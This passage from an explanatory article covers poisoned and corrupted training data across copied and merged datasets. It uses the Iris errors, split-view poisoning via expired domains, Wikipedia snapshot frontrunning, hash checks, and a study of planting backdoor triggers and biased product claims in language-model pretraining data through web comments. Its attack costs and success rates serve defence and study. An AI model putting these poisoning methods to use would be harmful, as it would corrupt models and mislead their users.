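# Poisoned training data across copied and merged datasets, and how corrupted or inconsistent copies are found and reconciled

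## What poisoned data is, and what counts as a copy of a dataset

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training samples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. It is one form of data corruption, which is any unwanted change to a dataset's content, whether intended or not. Both are harder to deal with because researchers and companies mirror datasets, upload them again under other names, filter them, relabel them and merge them into larger ones, carrying the bad samples along. Whoever finds a bad sample in one version then has to work out who else has it, whether the other versions have the same fault, and which version is right.

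### Poisoning and accidental corruption

A sample is one item a model learns from, such as a photograph, an email, a passage of text, or a row of measurements. Many samples come with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "spam" or the name of a species. A model's training set is all the samples used to fit it. The poison rate is the share of the training set that an attacker has poisoned, counted in samples or, for text, in tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

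Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the damage can make the whole model unusable; *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also calls it "untargeted" or "indiscriminate" poisoning. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which Nelson and colleagues wrote spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail as well. A cruder method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and leaves the samples alone. It may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to work, and the damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so NIST regards availability attacks as usually detectable.

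Other poisoning adds one behaviour and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned samples that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST's first example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists less visible triggers, such as imperceptible image patterns, particular sentences and a style of writing. Because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, usual evaluation methods can miss a backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. Some targeted attacks use no trigger. The attacker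 picks a few inputs in advance, and the model gets those wrong. A poisoned sample can also have a correct label, because some attacks alter only the image or the file.

Accidental corruption happens when, for example, someone mistypes a digit or a conversion program cuts off the end of a field. It tends to harm a model less than deliberate poisoning does. Large neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their labels, but a tiny amount of error chosen by an attacker can cause specific mistakes. The number of bad samples in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the harm they can do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite earlier attacks that worked with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned, or one sample in 100,000.

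The two kinds of corruption look alike when two copies are compared, though. A label that reads "cat" in one copy and "dog" in the other could have been changed deliberately or by accident. Determining intent usually requires other evidence, such as who uploaded the file and when.

The real cases of deliberate poisoning that NIST documents involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them: Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted less than a day on Twitter in 2016. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning a web-scale training dataset was feasible and cheap, but they knew of no real attack on one.

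### Copies, derivatives and lists of addresses

A copy is any stored version of a dataset that is meant to hold the same samples as another, so a mirror with two wrong rows is still a copy. A derivative is a dataset that someone has made from another by selecting, relabelling, converting or rewriting its samples, and a collection is a dataset made by merging several existing ones. An auditor comparing two copies has to explain every difference. Most differences between a dataset and its derivative are deliberate, so the auditor has to set those aside to find the unwanted ones.

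Some datasets record content that keeps changing. A snapshot is a stored record of such content as it stood at one time. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, publish snapshots regularly. Differences between the March and April snapshots are expected and don't mean that either is wrong, but two downloads of the March snapshot should be identical.

A URL-list dataset consists of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the images or pages from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep maintainers from distributing the content directly. The list stays fixed after publication, but the owner of an address can change the content there at any time. An attacker can do the same by buying an address after it lapses,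 which is called split-view poisoning. Carlini and colleagues observe that practitioners often treat such a list as if it fixed the content as well as the addresses.

The word "distributed" can mislead here. Carlini and colleagues use "distributed dataset" only for lists of URLs, and call a published snapshot "centralized" even when thousands of people have downloaded it. "Distributed" also suggests federated learning, which NIST defines as several parties training a shared model by exchanging model updates without pooling their data. Those parties normally hold different samples by design. Disagreement between copies is a more general problem than either usage suggests, because it can arise for any dataset held in several places, including an ordinary file on ten servers.

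### Three senses of "the same"

Two copies can be the same in three senses, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

- **Same bytes.** The files match in every bit.
- **Same records.** The files hold the same samples with the same values and labels, in any order or format.
- **Same content.** The records go back to the same original things and carry the same information, though the stored values may differ.

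The Iris dataset is a convenient test case. It contains measurements of 150 flowers that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, and machine learning teachers still use it. *UCI iris* (phoyer, 2010) offered a copy in seven file formats, including CSV, XML and Matlab. These files contain the same records, but their bytes differ because each format encodes numbers in its own way. Even a much smaller change, such as sorting the rows or writing "5.0" instead of "5", produces a different file with the same data.

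*Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?* (Bezdek, Keller and colleagues, 1999) describes another version that fails the record test. Several papers had multiplied every value in Iris by ten to get whole numbers, then discussed the result as though it were the original. No measurement in that version equals its counterpart, but the information is the same, since dividing by ten restores the original. Whether the change matters depends on the method. Multiplying every measurement by ten also multiplies every distance between flowers by ten, so each flower keeps the same nearest neighbour and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same answers. A clustering program that groups flowers within 0.5 of each other will give quite different answers.

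"Same content" is harder to define for images. Bezdek and colleagues mention "Lena", a magazine photograph that became a standard test picture in image processing. This one photograph probably has many digital versions, from a poor early 6-bit scan to later ones with higher resolution. Two such scans are near-duplicates, meaning they have the same origin but are not identical bit for bit. No arithmetic turns one exactly into the other, so someone has to decide how much difference to accept.

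Two files with the same bytes have the same records and content, provided that they contain the samples themselves. If the files are lists of URLs, two laboratories can hold identical copies and still train on different pictures. Differing bytes prove little, because a harmless change of format and a poisoned sample both change the bytes.

The usual tool for comparing bytes is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, specifies a family of functions that compute such fingerprints, known as digests, for detecting whether data has changed since someone computed the digest. Digests under the standard are between 160 and 512 bits long, so two people can compare a few dozen characters in place of terabytes. Since there are far more possible files than digests, some files must share one;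 the security lies in the difficulty of finding them. NIST expects an approved function to make three searches computationally infeasible:

- finding any two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance)
- finding an input that produces a given digest (preimage resistance)
- finding a second input with the same digest as a specified first one (second preimage resistance)

An attacker who wants to replace a published file with a poisoned one without changing its digest has to find a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. An attacker who also wrote the original file could prepare clean and poisoned versions with the same digest if collisions were easy to find. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the test also rejects images that have only been resized, cropped or re-encoded, since these edits change the digest too. A matching digest doesn't mean that the data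 is correct. If a repository computes a digest from a file with two wrong rows, every faithful download of that file will pass.

### The Iris data

That last situation is close to what happened with the Iris dataset. The botanist Edgar Anderson collected the data in 1935. It covers 50 flowers from each of three species, *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*, and gives four measurements in centimetres for each flower: sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width. That makes 600 numbers, few enough to check by hand.

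While writing a book on pattern recognition, Bezdek and colleagues noticed that two textbooks, one by Johnson and Wichern and one by Chien, gave different petal lengths for flower 90. They then downloaded the copy at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), whose repository was a standard source of machine-learning datasets, on 7 September 1998. That copy had errors in two other flowers. The faulty numbers are in bold in the table.

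| Flower | Species | Values in Fisher's paper | Faulty values | Source of the faulty values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | *setosa* | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.2 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, **0.1** | UCI repository |
| 38 | *setosa* | 4.9, 3.6, 1.4, 0.1 | 4.9, **3.1**, **1.5**, 0.1 | UCI repository |
| 90 | *versicolor* | 5.5, 2.5, 4.0, 1.3 | 5.5, 2.5, **5.0**, 1.3 | Chien's textbook |

Comparing the two textbooks showed only that they disagreed. To decide which was right, Bezdek and colleagues went back to Fisher's 1936 paper. They advised readers to do the same rather than trust the table in their own article. Iris is a lucky case because it has a printed original that nobody can overwrite.

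The UCI errors make flowers 35 and 38 identical to each other and to flower 10, whose measurements (4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1) are correct. People preparing data routinely delete repeated rows because they assume the repeats are copying accidents. Doing that with these measurements would keep one of the three rows and remove two real flowers, leaving *setosa* with 48. It would also remove the wrong numbers, which might make the result look cleaner than it is. With Fisher's values restored, all three flowers differ, so none of them would be deleted.

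Bezdek and colleagues trusted that UCI would fix its file after their alert. As of May 2026, the page for UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* still carried a notice that the data differs from Fisher's article. The notice credits Steve Chadwick with identifying the errors and gives the correct values for samples 35 and 38. A copy of the data's description file on a computing platform, CoCalc's *Iris Plants Database* (1988), records that C. Blake added information about the discrepancy on 21 September of an unstated year. So the maintainers documented the errors and left the numbers unchanged. This keeps the file stable for anyone who wants to reproduce an older result, but it relies on users reading the description.

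The maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, instead corrected two wrong data points in version 0.20 to agree with Fisher's paper, according to the documentation of *load_iris*, the function that loads the dataset. Their copy now matches the one in the statistics language R but differs from UCI's, which has two wrong data points according to *Toy datasets* in the scikit-learn user guide. The same line of code therefore returns different data depending on which version of the library is installed.

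A copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, has a description that traces the data to UCI through Kaggle, another data-sharing site, and repeats UCI's full warning, including the correct values. Rows 35 and 38 are still wrong, and both read 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1. Row 90 is correct, with a petal length of 4. Someone who reads the page can quickly correct the errors, but a program that loads the rows gets the wrong numbers, and the page listed 6,428 downloads in a month. This copy also numbers its rows, so a search for rows that match in every column would find no duplicates, while a search that ignored the numbering would find flowers 10, 35 and 38.

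These errors probably matter little for most results. Three wrong numbers out of 600 are unlikely to change which of two very different methods does better, and Bezdek and colleagues report no published finding that the errors overturned. But with only 150 flowers, one extra mistake changes a method's accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point, so two papers whose results differ by that much may have run equally good methods on different copies of the data. By 1999 perhaps a thousand papers had used Iris. Bezdek and colleagues tried to find out which version was used in the examples they discussed in their book, but found it nearly impossible because the papers named the dataset without identifying the copy.

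## How two people downloading the same dataset can receive different data

The copies of Iris differ because somebody stored different numbers in them. With a URL-list dataset, two people can use the same unaltered list and get different pictures because the websites changed between their downloads. Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit have a similar weakness, since a snapshot can indefinitely keep an edit that was on the live page for only an hour. In a 2023 study, revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit these weaknesses. They named the attacks split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning, respectively.

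### Split-view poisoning

The maintainer of a URL-list dataset publishes web addresses, each paired with a label or caption for the content that was there at a particular time. A user downloads the content later. If the owner of an address has replaced the picture in the meantime, the user receives the new picture with the old caption.

To exploit this, an attacker must control some of the addresses, which they can do cheaply by buying expired domains. A domain is the part of a web address that names the site, such as example.org. Its holder pays a regular fee to keep it. If the payments stop, anyone can register the name and take over every address under it, including image addresses that a dataset listed years before. Criminals already buy expired domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware to programs that still fetch code from the old address.

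The attacker in the study is fairly weak. They can't alter the list of addresses or change a caption, and they don't know who will download the data or when. But once they buy a domain on the list, they decide what every later visitor to it receives. People who downloaded the data before the purchase have clean copies, so clean and poisoned copies are both in use under the same name.

The attack works only if the content can change after publication and the user doesn't check whether it has. Storing the images with the dataset prevents such changes, though few maintainers can do that. Users can also detect changes by comparing each download with a published hash.

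### What the attack would cost

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. Three of them pair photographs of faces with names, and the other seven pair images with captions from web pages. In May and August 2022, they used two data centres to look up every domain listed in the datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name, and as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, also offered it for sale. They left out names that speculators had already bought, which tend to be expensive and slow to acquire. Then they worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar.

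| Dataset | Released | Samples (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
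| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could control between 0.01% and 0.61% of the images, depending on the dataset. The text of the revised paper gives 0.02% to 0.79%, but those figures come from the 2023 version, in which the budget was 10,000 dollars. For 60 dollars a year, which would be enough for some purposes, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000).

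Older datasets have more expired domains, but a new dataset can have them too. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total to buy. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected early to expire.

To test whether so few images could change a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Since a real attacker could not edit the captions, they picked 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words, using only images from domains that together cost at most 1,000 dollars. For six of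 the words, the trained model classified the unrelated picture as the chosen word. In a second test, they attached ten harmless pictures to captions that the dataset's own index marks as unsafe. The CLIP-based safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged nine of these pictures as unsuitable. Because retraining is expensive, all twenty attacks shared one training run, and the success rates are only rough.

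The attack also works only if people still download from the lists. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every image request with "not found", and logged the requests. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule cut the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the rule would miss a download spread over several machines.

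Carlini and colleagues conclude that people request newer datasets more often, but the download counts don't follow age closely. PubFig, the oldest of the ten, had more downloads than any of the four from 2022. Size also seems to matter, since people rarely download the billion-image lists whole and more often take a smaller selection such as LAION-Aesthetics. The strict rule leaves those users out, even though they also receive any poisoned address from the large list that their selection includes.

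### Searching for attacks already under way

Someone could have done all this before 2023, so Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, they had the original image files to compare against. Among domains with more than ten images, a comparison of visual similarity found one suspect, a speculator's domain that returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing cryptographic hashes found two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the site had only re-encoded its images.

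Researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, so they compared the numerical summaries that CLIP had computed from the images in 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images (about 45% of the dataset) had changed, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

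This is decent evidence against a large attack on either dataset up to 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one. An attacker needs only a handful of domains, and a sample of a few thousand out of 4.2 million could easily miss them. Images also change so often for harmless reasons that a change is hardly suspicious by itself.

### Checking downloads against published hashes

To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each item's original content, such as its SHA-256 hash, alongside the address and caption. The user hashes each download and discards it if the hashes differ. Someone who has bought a domain can't get a poisoned image past this check without finding one that has the same hash as the original (a second preimage). The check still depends on an honest maintainer, and someone who broke into the maintainer's systems could give some users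 a different list with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what each list contained, so that users could notice the substitution.

The main drawback of checking hashes is false alarms, because harmless edits also change the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore reject 1.8 million images, 62% of those still available, and leave the user with a third of the original dataset. Nearly all the rejected images are probably harmless, since the search for attacks in the same dataset found little.

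Most of these would pass a check based on a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays similar when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes for this reason. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so this looser check gives little protection against the attack.

Before the study, maintainers had published few useful hashes. The hash in LAION-5B covered the text of the address and caption, so it would still match after someone replaced the image. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes of the images themselves but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes. The PubFig program did so only if the user ran a separate script.

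They then wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with SHA-256 hashes of the image contents: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. LAION made checking downloaded images against the hashes optional for LAION-400M, because many users would rather have more data than more security. It later used its stored hashes to find entries to delete.

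The conference reviewers accepted the study but objected that its attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in those checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had come out without them since the first version of the paper. The reply is fair but overstated. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images whose published metadata includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, described as a "safeguard for data poisoning".

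CommonPool's hashes cannot reveal that an image changed before the dataset's makers downloaded it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that they took addresses and captions from Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022 and then downloaded the images. A site could have changed hands between the crawl and the download. The hash would then be computed from the new owner's picture, and every later user would receive the same wrong image.

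### Whether people check in 2025 and 2026

Publishing only addresses is still normal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that anyone who wants CommonPool has to scrape the web for it. Most people probably use img2dataset, a free program that made about three quarters of the requests to the domains in Carlini and colleagues' study. The same researchers added an option to img2dataset that checks SHA-256 hashes during the download.

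That option is off unless the user turns it on. With the default settings, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image but does not compare it with anything, according to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software (version 1.47.0, as of October 2026). The page recommends the comparison for users who want to be "extra safe", but notes that the comparison also rejects some images that are still good. There seems to be no published count of the option's users.

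The example command on the page uses MD5, a hash function for which attackers can easily produce collisions. Checking MD5 hashes still stops someone who buys a domain later from swapping in a different image, but it doesn't stop someone who owned the site from the start and prepared two images with the same hash.

By default, the program records a hash of each image before resizing the image, so two people can later compare their records and find every image on which their downloads differ, even if they chose different sizes. They should expect many differences unrelated to poisoning, because by default the program also gives up on an image after ten seconds without retrying and skips images whose owners have since asked AI developers not to use them.

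### Frontrunning poisoning

Split-view poisoning requires lasting control of an address. An attacker can usually control a Wikipedia page for only a few minutes, until another editor undoes the change. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so people who train models use its snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model, and BERT's makers advised others to download the latest snapshot. If a false statement is on the page when the export program reads it, the snapshot will include it, even if an editor removes it from the page soon afterwards.

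Reverting an edit adds a new revision to the live page but does not change an existing snapshot. The next snapshot will have the corrected text, but the earlier one keeps the false statement, as does any dataset made from it. A person who doubts a passage in the snapshot and looks it up on Wikipedia will find the correct version. To see what happened, they would have to search the page's edit history for the revision that was live when the export program read the page.

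The attack works only if the attacker can predict when the export program will read the page and editors don't revert the edit before then. In 2022 the timing was easy to predict. Exports of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several processes ran in parallel, each reading its share of the articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, so an article that was read five hours into one export would be read about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within 30 minutes of their best estimate of when the program had read the page, and that estimate was itself uncertain by about 30 minutes.

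This way of working also means that a snapshot doesn't show Wikipedia at any single moment. It can include an edit to one article and omit an earlier edit to another.

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of past edits to measure how quickly editors react, so that they didn't have to vandalise any articles themselves. They identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these times with their predictions, they estimated that an attacker who made one well-timed edit to every article would get 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot.

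Nobody could do that in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. For an attacker interested in a few particular articles, 6.5% is better read as roughly the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is probably an underestimate, because the calculation assumes the timing least favourable to the attacker wherever the true time is uncertain, and a determined attacker could try again each time an edit is reverted.

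Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of those languages, the rate was higher than in English. Smaller sites export faster and change less between runs, so the timing is more predictable. Multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a poisoned article could make up a larger part of what a model learns in a given language.

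### Randomising or delaying snapshots

One defence is for the program to read the articles in random order over a longer period. The attacker then has to keep the false text in place for the whole run to be sure that the program reads it. If editors take an average time Δ to revert vandalism and the run lasts a time T, the method protects about 1 − Δ/T of the articles from a single malicious edit. On English Wikipedia, where Δ is 2.5 hours, a 24-hour run would protect about 90%. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't keep putting the text back from new accounts.

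The more thorough defence would be for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. By the study's figures, when editors revert an edit, they do so within five minutes about 50% of the time and within a day about 90% of the time, so the delay would cut the vandalism in the snapshot by a factor of five. The data would be slightly older and the export more complicated. Neither defence helps much with articles that few people watch, or with changes that look reasonable to a human reader.

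Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors to undo malicious changes, and web pages can legitimately change in any way at any time. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if it accompanies the same image on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

Wikipedia's exports have changed since the study, apparently for unrelated reasons. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, decided to release a new set of export files and end the mid-month runs, according to its public work log *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to the new files. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances each year, but each snapshot remains the latest for longer.

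The new files also come from a different process. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* sets out a design in which software stores page changes as they happen, and its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes work on exporting from that stored history. An October 2024 status note from the foundation says a regular job compares the history with copies of Wikipedia's database and fixes missing or wrong revisions. This catches accidental corruption but not vandalism, because a vandal's edit is a genuine revision and is the same in both places.

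None of these documents mentions a random order or a waiting period for reversions. If the new export takes every page as it stood at one fixed moment, an attacker will have less to predict. The old system still produces one widely used file, which contains the current articles without their discussion pages, so the study's timing method may still work there. Users can partly protect themselves by downloading the new full-history files, which are much larger, and taking the most recent revision of each article that stood for at least a day. This has much the same effect as a delayed snapshot.

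## How poisoned samples spread when datasets are copied and merged

A swapped picture or false edit rarely stays in the download or snapshot that first contained it, because other people build datasets from that copy, and more people build on theirs. A reuse graph shows these connections, with each dataset as a point and an arrow from it to every dataset built from it. Researchers can follow the arrows forward from a poisoned dataset to find others that may contain the same poison, or backward from a dataset with a suspicious sample to find the sample's possible sources.

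A sample can pass through several copies and merges in a row, and at each step someone may drop, relabel or reword it. It can also reach the same collection from one source by several routes. If every step keeps the sample and nobody removes duplicates, the collection holds one entry for each route.

### A map of chest X-ray datasets

*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, August 2020) includes a graph of this kind. By then, researchers had proposed hundreds of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images and trained most of them on public data. The survey covers 23 datasets, several of which reuse images from others in the group.

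One chain of copies starts at a hospital institute in Hannover, which published 240 X-rays from 71 patients. A larger collection called Cohen/IEEE 8032 includes these X-rays, along with images from publications and websites. GeneralBlockchain's dataset is a snapshot of that collection, to which two radiologists added outlines of the lungs, medical tubes and signs of disease. Anyone who finds a faulty Hannover image in the GeneralBlockchain dataset therefore has to trace it back through Cohen/IEEE 8032 to the Hannover dataset.

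The same map includes an example of how an image can enter a merged dataset by several routes. One small dataset consists of images of 48 patients from Figure 1, a website where doctors share cases. The Cohen collection also draws on case-sharing sites, so someone who merges the two could get the same X-ray twice, perhaps with different labels.

What a derivative dataset inherits depends on how its makers built it. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues identified derivatives whose makers kept the images but replaced the labels. For example, the US National Institutes of Health published about 120,000 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and other teams had radiologists relabel subsets of about 30,000 and 18,000 images. These subsets avoid the original's wrong labels but still inherit any damaged images they include. Relabelling would also weaken a BadNets-style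 attack, because the radiologists would give an image with the attacker's patch its true label. It would do little against poisoned images that already have correct labels.

The map shows where images could have been copied, but not how many images any two datasets share. It also relies on maintainers documenting their sources, so it has no arrows for undocumented copies.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

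Most large text datasets come from the web, and the steps between a web page and a finished dataset remove most of what was there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often poison would get through. Their attacker owns no websites and has no access to the training process, but can post comments on other people's pages automatically. The method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

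P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it remains after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts the plain text. It must then pass the filters that dataset makers use to remove unwanted pages.

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and looked for signs of a comment system. To avoid harming real sites, they edited the stored pages instead of posting comments online, replacing existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, a large public text dataset for training language models.

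| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three filters together | 5.5% |
| **All steps together** | **0.13%** |

The study's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but its results give 0.13%, which matches the product of the three probabilities, 0.134%.

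The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the rest of the page. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments, but Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model repeatedly revise the comments in response to the filters' results, which didn't significantly improve survival. Removing duplicate pages made no difference either, presumably because two pages with the same comment still differ elsewhere. A more direct defence would be to separate comments from the rest of the page during text extraction and filter them more strictly.

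If each page an attacker tries has a 0.134% chance of ending up poisoned in the final dataset, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to try about 186,000. Most of those pages have no comment system, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability and estimate that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they think is feasible with automated posting.

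The 3.4% is probably too high, because it counts every page with a comment system as injectable. Of 372,883 such pages in a separate count, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the later steps equally often, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 poisoned pages would require about 820,000 attempts. Attackers can create accounts, so the true probability may lie between this and the original estimate. Spam filters and human moderators would lower it further, by an amount not measured here. The estimate also assumes that the comment is on the page when the crawler arrives. Frontrunning on Wikipedia has the same timing problem, although a comment on a neglected blog may stay up for years.

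Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they did not offer attackers a workable way to poison the data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. Advertisements usually load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, they found no text written by advertisers in the part of the page that a crawler would extract.

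### One crawl, several datasets

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other widely used text datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. A poisoned comment that Common Crawl saves once could therefore end up in all three, and in anything that people later build from them.

Each dataset has its own filters, and Graf and colleagues tested only those of Dolma 3. If the other two also kept 5.5% of the pages from which a comment had been extracted, and the three sets of filters worked independently, the chance that at least one dataset kept a given page would be 1 − (1 − 0.055)³, or about 16%. The real figure would be lower if the filters use similar rules and tend to keep the same pages. But if the filters differ at all, poison that one team removes can remain in another team's dataset and return when somebody merges the two.

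A merged dataset may also contain the same comment three times, once from each source dataset. If the makers of those datasets extracted the page's text in slightly different ways, the copies won't match exactly, and a program that deletes only exact duplicates will keep all three. An auditor who finds a false claim in all three datasets should not count them as independent sources, because the claim may come from a single comment.

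Graf and colleagues point out that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies, since Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished dataset. It also assumes that an attacker comments on every page that allows it.

### What survives rewriting

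Dataset makers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The rewritten copies keep few of the original words. Graf and colleagues tested what poison would remain after such rewriting. They took pages that had passed every filter, added one of four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 documents.

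| Kind of poison | What the test looked for | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | Verbatim repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the poison that depended on an exact string, but about two thirds of the ordinary false claims survived. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, though their triggers usually did not. A rewritten dataset may therefore lose its source's backdoor but keep the same false or harmful content.

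An auditor comparing the original dataset with its paraphrased copy can easily confirm with a text search that a trigger is missing, but a paraphrased claim is harder to find because it has no fixed wording. The results apply to one rewriting model with one prompt, and a looser or more literal paraphrase might preserve more or less of the poisoned content.

### What the planted claims did to models

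Graf and colleagues then trained models on data with planted claims to see whether such small amounts mattered. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company, put 40 into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data preferred the attacker's choice 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to these rates, first after the main training and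 then after instruction tuning, which is further training on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation.

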